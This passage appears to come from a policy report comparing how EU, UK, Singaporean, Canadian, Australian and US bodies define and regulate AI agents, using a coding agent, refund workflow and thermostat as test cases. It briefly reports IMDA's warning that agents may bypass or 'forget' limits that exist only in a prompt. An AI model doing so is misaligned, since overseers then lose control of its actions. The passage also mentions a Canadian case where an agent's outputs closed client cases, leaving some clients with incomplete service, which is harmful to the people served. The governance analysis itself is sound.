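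On 9 November, NIST released its latest terminology in a draft report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which contains a taxonomy of attacks on AI and a glossary of security terms. Comments are open until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and has a separate index for them. NIST intends the vocabulary to inform other standards, so these terms could be used well beyond the report.

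### The European drafts

In request M/613, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that turn the AI Act's requirements into technical detail. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues reviewed the working documents of January 2026 and report that the drafts don't use "agent" as a normative category, meaning that no requirement applies to a system because it is an agent.

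Only one of the seven main drafts had completed public enquiry, the stage at which a draft opens for outside comment, by early 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Public in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Detailed text |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Scope only |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Scope only |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Scope only |
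| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Scope only |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Scope only |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Scope only |

CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

A standard can cover agents without naming them as a category. A cybersecurity standard can limit what any AI system may do with its tools, and Nannini and colleagues note that the draft treats open-ended code execution as a risk. That would cover a coding agent, whatever it was called. They think the logic of the Act requires standards for systems that use tools to address where limits on access should be enforced.

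It is unclear how well the finished standards will do this. Because most of the drafts are confidential, Nannini and colleagues largely infer their content from the law the drafts are meant to implement. They acknowledge this, but their expectations depend on the drafters having reasoned the same way. They also report that recent catalogues of attacks on agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. The Future Society, a nonprofit they cite, says the standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

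The drafts may also carry over the confusion about autonomy. The risk management draft requires companies to consider a system's level of autonomy, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which is close to the OECD's, refers to varying levels of it. But ISO/IEC 22989 is also a European standard, and a company that took its definition of autonomy literally could report that a coding agent has none, even if the agent runs all night unsupervised.

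## How does EU law cover AI agents without defining them?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so it covers them through its definitions of an "AI system", in Article 3(1), and of a general-purpose AI model. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the first definition and describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This is much closer to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls automation, so a company that reported its coding agent as having no autonomy would be using the wrong definition for the Act.

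Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this definition into seven elements and explains each one. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

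### The elements of the definition

A coding agent has every element the definition requires. So does a spam filter, which the Commission uses as an example of an AI system:

| Element | Coding agent | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on computers | Runs on computers |
| Autonomy | Produces commands that nobody specified | Labels messages without a person choosing the label |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | May keep notes from earlier tasks | May keep learning from users' corrections |
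| Objectives | Completing the task, plus any goals it acquired in training | Labelling messages correctly |
| Inference | Its model learned from text to predict what comes next | Its model learned from emails that people had labelled |
| Outputs | Commands, code and messages | A prediction that a message is spam |
| Influence on an environment | Changes files and runs programs | Keeps messages out of the inbox |

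As the Commission reads it, the autonomy element excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A system has enough autonomy if it can generate an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person had to supply the input. A chat assistant therefore qualifies, and so does a coding agent that needs approval for each command, because the developer approves the command but doesn't write it. The degree of autonomy matters later, when a provider works out what human oversight a system needs.

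Adaptiveness is optional under Article 3(1), which says only that a system "may" have it. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. Whether the Act applies therefore doesn't depend on whether a language model with frozen weights can adapt through its context, though that question matters a great deal for Kenton and colleagues' causal test.

Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour" of the system, and can come from its training data or its interaction with its environment. An agent's current task fits neither description neatly, because the user supplies it in a prompt. The agent will still count as having an objective, because almost anything does under this test. An observer who takes the intentional stance also deduces goals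 from behaviour, and McGregor and colleagues proved that for any deterministic behaviour, there is some goal that fits it. The European Commission doesn't explain how to choose between goals that fit equally well.

The two coding agents produce different types of output on Article 3(1)'s list, but the article covers both. According to the Commission, a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically, so the agent that waits for approval produces recommendations and the agent that runs commands unsupervised produces decisions. Changing files or data is enough to meet the last element of the definition, because the environment can be virtual or physical.

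### What falls outside

The inference element excludes the most software. A system meets it if its builders used machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based method, as in early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that doctors supplied. Every agent built around a language model meets it, and so does the refund workflow, because a model labels each email even though fixed code does everything else. The thermostat doesn't meet it because a person wrote its only rule.

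The European Commission describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition:

- Software that speeds up or approximates established methods of mathematical optimisation. One example is a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can allocate bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching ahead for the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play well.
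- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The boundary has little to do with agency. The chess program compares the consequences of its moves and picks the one that best serves its goal. The spam filter doesn't do this, yet the Act covers it. Excluding the chess program is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own list of logic-based AI techniques, which includes "search and optimisation methods", since minimax is a search method.

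The Commission excludes the satellite example, which uses machine learning to help run a physical system, because it does not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system falls in this category. By that standard, the age of a technique can matter more than what the system does. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and gives no complete list of systems, so a company with a borderline product must use its own judgement.

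These doubts affect few current agents, since nearly all of them contain a language model. They matter more for older automation. A program made only of handwritten rules is outside the Act even if it pays invoices without human supervision, although it would count as an "electronic agent" under the US law on electronic signatures.

Qualifying as an AI system often has no practical consequence. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The requirements for a system depend on its use, on whether it interacts with people or generates content, and on the model it contains.

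### Rules for the system and rules for the model

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission accepts that people use "AI agent" inconsistently. It sees broad agreement only that an agent processes input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment, for example through function calls (also called tool calls). An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and typically counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission writes "typically" because the term has no legal definition that would let it be more precise. It still considers the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for both apply.

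The Commission singles out two of the rules for systems, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It thinks providers may need to build safeguards into an agent to comply with these bans.

The Act's stricter rules for models apply to those with systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk under criteria in Annex XIII, even if the model doesn't reach the Act's computing threshold. The Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it makes this decision. Something close to agenticness can therefore trigger legal duties without a definition of an agent.

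A model's tools depend on the scaffold, which another company may have built. Osmond and Jego give the example of an old model with write access to a database. An assessor who tested that model alone would learn little about what the finished product could do. To judge a model's autonomy, the Commission therefore has to decide which tools and scaffold to assume.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also manage that risk, and they can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they do. The Commission points to seven passages in the code's Safety and Security chapter as examples of how the code deals with autonomous capabilities and agentic use. They are point 7 of Measure 5.1; points 5 and 7 of Appendix 1.3.1; points 1, 4 and 12 of Appendix 1.3.3; and a passage in the second paragraph of Appendix 3.2.

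The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office is following developments and will consider strategies for agents' risks "if need be". It has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### What agents must disclose

The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain Article 50 of the Act and are much more specific about agents. Providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one (Article 50(1)), and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text (Article 50(2)).

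The Commission applies Article 50(1) to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with other people while it carries out a task. Its examples of such tasks include making bookings, managing correspondence and negotiating contracts. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that emails a plumber for a customer would have to say that it is an AI and name the customer.

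When providers can't predict whom an agent will contact, the Commission expects them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation, and at every new interaction. One clear notice at the start is enough for most AI systems, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them.

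The duty still applies when an agent works through other agents that deal with people directly. Calls between machines are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

The duty to name the person behind the agent addresses the gap that Whitt identified in OpenAI's scale, which has no component for whose interests a system serves. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. But the legal basis for this duty is weak, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines aren't binding. A provider could therefore argue in court that it doesn't have to name anyone.

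The duty to name the company a system acts for applies specifically to "AI agents", but the passage that introduces this duty doesn't define them. The maker of an ordinary customer-service chatbot already has to disclose that the chatbot is AI. The maker has to decide whether the chatbot is an agent to know whether it must also name the company.

### How the duties apply to the test systems

The Commission lists coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, but there is an exception where the use of AI is obvious. One of the Commission's examples is a coding chatbot available only to professional developers. The maker of a coding agent sold only to professionals could probably rely on this exception for the agent's exchanges with its user. The exception wouldn't cover comments the agent posted on a public software project, where other people might take it for a human contributor.

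Most of a coding agent's work also needs no marks, because the Commission exempts source code, the comments within it, and the agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests. Text that an agent writes for people normally needs marks. The README file in Bolin's example is harder to classify. Such files often use a markup language, which the Commission counts as source code when a computer is meant to interpret it, but people read them as ordinary text.

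Human supervision can remove the duty to disclose in one situation. If an employee properly reviews an AI-written reply and sends it while acting as the customer's main contact, the customer isn't interacting directly with the AI. The possibility of human review isn't enough to remove the duty.

The refund workflow is a borderline case. The European Commission excludes automatic replies that involve no AI, such as out-of-office messages, and includes systems that tailor their responses to what people write. The customer writes to the workflow and receives an answer, but the model only chooses a label, and fixed code decides the refund and sends the reply. A provider could reasonably argue either way, though disclosing the AI would take little effort.

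### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and gave older generative systems four more months to add marks. The main dates for agents are now:

| Rules | When they matter for an agent | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | The agent manipulates people harmfully, for example | 2 February 2025 |
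| General-purpose AI models | A company provides the model inside the agent | 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure of AI, Article 50(1) | The agent interacts directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of content, Article 50(2) | The agent generates audio, images, video or text for people | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if it was on the market before August |
| High-risk systems | The agent has a use that the Act classifies as high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

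An agent that interviews job applicants must already tell them that it is AI, but the requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, won't apply to it until December 2027.

The Commission and national authorities gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities supervise most systems, but the AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office would therefore supervise a model developer's own coding agent, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent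 built on the same model.

The transparency duties in Article 50 applied from 2 August, but the guidelines explaining them became official later. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) deferred formal adoption until every language version was ready. By 5 November, the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the text in 23 languages and described it as adopted.

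### Two EU definitions of agentic AI

Two descriptive EU publications define "agentic AI", but neither has legal force. Both use the term only for several coordinated agents, as the OECD does.

The first is the *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), an annual review of technology trends by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The report describes an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals. Agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" and dividing larger objectives among them. It also plans, keeps a memory across tasks and learns from feedback. In the report's medical example, one agent analyses scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third combines the results to suggest diagnoses, and a fourth coordinates the work.

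In a November 2025 report, the EDPS found that most practical applications were individual agents under significant human oversight, and concluded that these "cannot be considered Agentic AI". This is inconsistent with the report's foreword, in which Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, describes agentic AI as systems that make decisions, act and achieve goals without constant human intervention. A single agent could do that. Some of the privacy risks in the report also don't require several agents. For example, a single agent built into a device's operating system could have extensive access to the device owner's data.

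The second publication is a report on the European agentic AI landscape. According to a post on the Commission's Futurium site, the StepUp StartUps consortium published it in January 2026. Osmond and Jego treat the report as the Commission's own and quote its description of agentic AI as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". They call this a categorical error because several models that only exchange messages may have little effect on the outside world.

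The report describes agentic AI as focused on "autonomous decision-making and action" and able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks". This wording may come partly from a vendor, since both phrases also appear in the Google Cloud definition that Osmond and Jego quote elsewhere in their survey. The EDPS definition seems to draw more on academic work, since the EDPS reading list includes a paper by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee. Inria quotes them as contrasting agentic AI with AI agents and listing "multi-agent collaboration" and "persistent memory" among the features of agentic AI.

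Public bodies in the EU don't agree on what a single agent is either. The European Commission's call for research proposals, *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*, describes agents as systems powered by large AI models that plan, use tools and act autonomously. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an agent much more broadly, as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. This definition could include a chat assistant without tools.

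### The case for technology-neutral drafting

This disagreement is a good reason to keep such definitions out of the Act. If lawmakers had adopted the EDPS's definition of agentic AI, their rules would have covered very little in November 2025, because the EDPS itself thought most applications didn't qualify. Coding agents that worked alone would have been exempt. A company could also have escaped the rules by redesigning a product to use one agent instead of several, without changing what the product did.

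EU law covers AI agents through technology-neutral drafting, which attaches duties to what a system does or its intended purpose, whatever technology it uses. Under Recital 12 of the AI Act, the definition of an AI system should be flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological change. Article 50 applies to an agent that writes to a customer for the same reason that it applies to a chatbot, and the provider can't avoid it by calling the product an assistant. The Commission can also revise its guidelines without new legislation, and it plans to review those on Article 50 as products and experience develop.

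The Act's history supports this argument only in part. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal didn't mention generative AI, and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 created a risk that the Act would be out of date before it became law. Lawmakers responded by adding rules for general-purpose models. Broad wording may bring a new technology within a law's scope, but the law's existing duties may not suit it.

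People who want a definition make a similar objection. Inria recommends a shared technical definition of agentic AI that can evolve and serve as a foundation for regulation. Osmond and Jego argue that the Act's general terms miss the engineering decisions that determine what an agent can do, such as its tool permissions and the code that runs its loop. Their argument is stronger as a criticism of the Act's duties than of its definitions, because lawmakers could require limits on tool permissions for every AI system that uses tools without deciding which of those systems are agents.

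Neutral drafting is harder when a duty applies only to agents, such as the duty to name the person behind an agent. But the Commission could still replace the term "AI agents" with a description of the feature that makes the disclosure useful, and apply the duty to any AI system that deals with other people on someone's behalf.

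## What working definitions do regulators outside the EU use?

Regulators in the UK, Singapore, Canada and Australia have written their own descriptions of AI agents, but none of these descriptions is binding. In the UK, where regulators have explained their approach in the most detail, a company's duties come from rules that apply whether or not its product is an agent.

UK regulators have published two descriptions of agentic AI. The first is in a January 2026 report by the ICO, the data protection regulator, which presents the report as early thinking rather than guidance. The second is in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published in March by the DRCF, a forum in which the ICO works with the regulators for competition, financial services and communications. The DRCF warns readers not to treat the paper as the current or future policy of any of its members.

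The other three governments have published practical advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, is for organisations that want to deploy agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is for federal departments. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added best-practice guidance on agents to the government's technical standard for AI.

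| Source | Key words | Main property | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Models "integrated ('scaffolded') with other tools" | The parts of the system | Foresight report, not guidance |
| DRCF | "Increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments" | Effects on the world | Foresight paper, not policy |
| Government of Canada | "perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals" | Action towards a goal | Guidance for federal bodies |
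| IMDA | "independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over multiple steps | Planning and acting in several steps | Guidance for organisations |
| Digital Transformation Agency | "may autonomously plan tasks, coordinate work, and trigger actions" | Planning and action | Best-practice guidance for agencies |

### What the model is connected to

The ICO defines agentic AI as a system in which developers have connected a language model, or another large general model, to tools, databases, memory or an operating system. It is fairly easy to check whether a product meets this definition, because anyone with access to the product can list the model's connections. The definition also makes agency a property of the product, since the same model can be more or less agentic depending on its tools.

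A data protection regulator has a practical reason to look at a system's connections, because personal data can enter or leave through each one. The ICO found that a system's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies. One of its examples of poor design is a system linked to databases it doesn't need for its task.

But the ICO's report also narrows the subject by describing agentic AI by its abilities. It says agentic systems are likely to show four capabilities "to some extent": perception, planning or something like reasoning, action, and learning and memory. The report concentrates on systems that can pursue goals autonomously, adapt to new situations and show some capacity for reasoning. It leaves out agents that perform one task and can't learn new approaches, as well as chatbots without external tools, which some companies also sell as "AI agents".

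The refund workflow fits one description but not the other. It has the right parts (a language model, an order database and a payment system), but it follows a fixed path and learns nothing. This mismatch is harmless in a foresight report. It would matter more in the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making that the ICO is developing, because a company might read the narrower description as exempting such workflows.

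The ICO also lists five measures that researchers use to evaluate agents: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world), goal complexity, generality and underspecification. Most resemble items in the lists by Shavit and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues.

Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, also looks beyond the model. In September 2026, it published guidance on how the "harness", another word for the scaffold, affects security, governance and operational risk. The scaffold is a sensible focus for security because it carries out every tool call and so can block any of them.

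### Acting on the world

The DRCF defines AI agents by their direct effects on real-world environments. The word "increasingly" in its definition describes a trend, so it doesn't help decide whether a particular product is an agent. The explanation that follows gives a more useful test, which is whether the system uses the information it finds in an "autonomous plan–act loop" to complete a task with several steps. Looking up information isn't enough, because many assistants can search the web.

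The DRCF includes agents that use any kind of algorithm, including recommender systems, so an agent doesn't need a language model. It says the key question is whether the technology lets a service take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. A system can meet this test without following the plan–act loop. For example, a program that chooses the next video for a viewer takes in data, makes a decision and acts, but may never plan a task. The DRCF doesn't try to settle on a common definition for the four regulators in its paper, and the definition it uses is much broader than the one the ICO had published two months earlier.

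The Government of Canada likewise says that agentic AI is "defined more by what the system does (acts)" than by the content it produces. An illustrative case in its guide shows why this definition can be hard to apply. A department designs an agent that only drafts replies to clients and routes their cases, but the department's ticketing system can mark a case as closed after certain replies or routing actions. During a surge in demand, the agent starts to trigger these closures, and some clients get incomplete service.

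The agent's designers meant it to produce content, and other software turned that content into an action. An assessor who examined only the agent would have missed this.

Canada's definition of an AI agent closely resembles the OECD's, but its guide's definition of agentic AI refers to "one or multiple coordinated AI agents". A coding agent that works alone can therefore qualify as agentic AI under Canada's definition but not the OECD's. Singapore also accepts a single agent, whereas the DRCF defines agentic AI as "systems of AI agents".

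### Planning over several steps

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent". Its original wording, quoted in Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), defined agentic AI as systems able to "plan across multiple steps" towards a set objective.

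The current version, which IMDA published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, changes the definition of agentic AI to software that consists of one or more AI agents. Planning remains in the description of an agent, which "usually" has some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action-taking over multiple steps towards a goal the user sets. IMDA added "decision-making" to this description after January.

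The change makes little practical difference, because a reader still has to know what an agent is. The words "usually" and "some degree" also allow a product to qualify without one of the features. IMDA focuses on agents that use generative models, though it recognises that others follow fixed rules.

The number of steps an agent takes is a weak guide to how much it can affect people. One agent might read a hundred files without changing anything, while another deletes a database with one command. IMDA avoids this problem by using the definition only to introduce the subject and assessing risk separately.

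Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes what agentic systems "may" do and says that recent advances show a need for clearer definitions. Its addendum contains 25 criteria specific to agents, covering matters such as how long an agent keeps data, which decisions need approval and how to test agents that interact. The government's existing technical standard covers AI systems more generally, so an agency that wrongly decides its system is not agentic would still have a standard to follow but could miss the extra criteria.

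### Three scales of autonomy

The DRCF, Canada and Singapore each describe levels of autonomy. The rows below run from least to most autonomous.

| DRCF | Government of Canada | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool:** does only what the user asks at that moment | **Assistive:** suggests meeting times, and a person sends the invitations | A human reviews and approves every action |
| **Assistant:** plans a few steps and proposes what to do next | **Semi-autonomous:** drafts an invitation for approval | A human approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over |
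| **Operator:** completes a limited workflow once the user authorises it | **High autonomy:** schedules a meeting from a general instruction and notifies the user | A human approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount |
| **Collaborator:** starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but seeks approval for high-impact decisions | **Adaptive autonomy:** watches for changes in people's availability and reschedules within limits | The agent needs no approvals, though someone may audit its actions later |
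| **Autonomous actor:** makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | | |

The three scales don't match, although the DRCF and IMDA both cite *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. IMDA's scale measures only how often a person must approve something. The upper levels of the other two also depend on whether the system starts work without a request.

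The coding agent with approvals is therefore at the bottom of IMDA's scale but at the second level of the DRCF's and Canada's scales. Without approvals, it moves to the top of IMDA's scale but only to the third level of the other two, because it still waits for the developer to give it a task. A company that said its product had "the highest level of autonomy" would need to name the scale.

The DRCF's scale also doesn't quite match its definition. The DRCF says in its paper that agents "do not merely assist", but it places most current agentic AI at the assistant or operator level. In March 2026 it called the collaborator level "mostly theoretical". Yet Canada's example of an agent that watches calendars and reschedules meetings is a fairly ordinary product, and it already fits much of the description of a collaborator.

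Human approval of an agent's actions doesn't always mean that anyone is exercising control. IMDA warns that people who must oversee agents continuously can become tired of alerts or trust the agent too readily. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves every command within a second is probably not reading them, so the agent has more autonomy in practice than it was designed to have.

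Canada and Australia give different advice on when to require approval. Canada's guide recommends a confirmation step whenever an agent changes a system's state, for example by sending a message or spending money, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially easy to reverse. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says agencies should use oversight such as "human-on-the-loop", in which the system runs by itself and people step in when necessary.

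### How Singapore grades risk

IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space. The action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement.

IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with a software engineering agent. An agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change files or access external systems, has considerable autonomy but a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has little autonomy but a large action-space. The distinction is useful, since Anthropic's study of tool calls also found that agents can perform harmless tasks with high autonomy.

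Risk then depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is:

| Makes a failure worse | Makes a failure more likely |
|---|---|
| The agent's use leaves little room for error | The agent chooses its own steps |
| It can access sensitive data | Its tasks are complex |
| It can send data to outside systems or disrupt them | It reads material from outside systems, which may be malicious |
| It can change data or take many kinds of action | An outside company provides or operates it |
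| Its actions are hard to reverse | The system is complex, for example because several agents interact |

A company can work through this table without first deciding whether its product is an agent. The refund workflow's fixed path lowers the likelihood of failure, but the system pays out money and reads emails from strangers, both of which add risk. IMDA notes that a fixed workflow may suit some uses better than an agent, so the assessment can lead a company to decide against using an agent.

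IMDA gives no weights or thresholds for these factors, so two companies could grade the same agent differently. This would be a problem if legal duties depended on the grade.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might turn the factors into rules. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its employees' IT requests. It scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

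- **Tier 1 (60% of requests)** includes password resets and requests for access. The agent proposes a solution, the employee confirms it, and no engineer is involved. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- **Tier 2 (30%)** includes failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it.
- **Tier 3 (10%)** includes security changes and the release of new software. The agent doesn't handle these.

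This scheme grades actions rather than agents, so the same agent has more freedom for some requests than for others. A definition that puts the whole product in one category can't allow for that variation.

Dayos's grading is open to question, however. It places password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't undo what the impostor did in the meantime. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence costs but no error rate, so it doesn't show that the tiers prevent harm.

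Under IMDA's measure of autonomy, an agent instructed to follow a detailed procedure is less autonomous than one told to use its own judgement. But in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its prompt, and recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible. A written procedure is therefore weaker evidence of low autonomy than code that stops the agent from taking other steps.

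### Regulation by activity

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses on the service an agent provides. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA advises technology providers and platforms to assess what their agents actually do. Activities that may need FCA authorisation include payments, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions.

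Parliament sets the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities, and a company can't avoid it by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA says it will use its powers, if necessary, against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. It therefore has legal powers to back its expectations, even though those expectations don't depend on a legal definition of an agent.

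A company has to repeat the assessment as its product changes, because the FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others only later. For example, a shopping agent that only compares kettle prices probably wouldn't need authorisation. If an update let it arrange a loan for the purchase, the company might need authorisation for credit broking, even if the model and the agent's autonomy stayed the same.

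Regulation by activity also covers systems that most definitions of an agent would exclude. A chat assistant without tools might need authorisation if it gave financial advice, while a coding agent that ran overnight without approvals might not concern the FCA if it only repaired software.

The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because its users decide what it does. One customer might ask it to book a restaurant and another to choose investments. The provider has to predict such requests and either block the regulated ones or obtain authorisation. Albu reports that the FCA accepts that these questions can be complex, especially when a language model relies on personalised context.

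A regulated firm must show that it understands how autonomous its systems are, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks in real time. Its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system.

What counts as an agent also matters when customers use their own agents. The FCA wants firms to work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs. A bank will need a practical way to distinguish such a payment from one that a customer scheduled in advance, since the customer is not present for either. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports that the FCA outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

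The CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, describes agents in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) by the tasks businesses give them, such as answering queries, processing refunds and recommending products. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that the guidance isn't binding, but consumer law applies equally whether a customer deals with a human or an AI agent. A business therefore can't avoid responsibility for a wrongly refused refund by arguing about whether its refund workflow is an agent.

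All four regulators in the DRCF agree that existing UK rules apply to agents. A single retail assistant could raise questions under data protection, cybersecurity, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law. Each regulator can act without a shared definition, but a company may have to assess the same product several times.

The regulators have since addressed "personal AI agents". DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing frameworks apply to these agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what its members expect of firms that bring these products to market. The word "personal" suggests that the category depends on whom the agent serves, a criterion that none of the UK's earlier definitions use.

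### Definitions in statutes and bills

*ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the regulator's report, states that agentic AI has no legal definition. Raji and Bashir cite Navaie, who found no clear one as of the end of 2025.

The US law on electronic signatures defines the older term "electronic agent". The refund workflow would qualify as one because it pays customers before any employee sees the case.

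In June, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a summary of a proposed US federal law, the AI AGENT Act. The draft would require an agent with access to a user's most sensitive data and accounts, such as email and credit cards, to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first.

This duty depends on what the user has entrusted to the agent, not on how well the agent plans. An agent that only reads and sorts a person's email could owe it, while a far more capable coding agent with no access to personal accounts might not.

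The draft is also meant to help start-ups' agents compete with the largest technology companies. If the final law gave such agents better access to online services, some companies would want their products to count as agents, whereas a definition that brings only duties gives them a reason to keep their products outside it.

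## Where do the definitions and the formal tests disagree about the same system?

Formal tests and governance definitions give conflicting answers about the same five systems, including the thermostat. The comparison below covers two formal tests and four definitions:

1. The causal test from Kenton and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently.
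2. MEG, the score from MacDermott and colleagues for how much better than chance a candidate goal predicts a system's choices.
3. OpenAI's four components of agenticness, from Shavit and colleagues.
4. The AI Act's definition of an AI system. It doesn't define agents, but it determines whether most of the Act's rules can apply to one.
5. The EDPS definition of agentic AI, which requires several coordinated agents.
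6. The planning definition in the January 2026 version of IMDA's framework, which covers systems that use AI agents to plan across multiple steps towards set objectives.

Some of these sources discuss similar systems, but none analyzes all five. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the sources' wording, and several depend on an assumption.

| System | Causal test | MEG | OpenAI's components | AI Act | Multi-agent definition | Planning definition |
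|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Maximum | Low | No | No | No |
| Chat assistant without tools | Unclear without an experiment | Depends on the goal | Middling | Yes | No | No |
| Refund workflow | No | High | Low, except for independent execution | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Coding agent without approvals | Probably | Probably high | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent with approvals | Probably | Probably high | High, except for independent execution | Yes | No | Yes |

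### Reasons for the verdicts

The thermostat and the refund workflow fail the causal test because neither would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone changed the payment system so that the instruction to pay customers charged them instead, the workflow would keep issuing that instruction, because its steps are fixed and the model inside it receives only the email.

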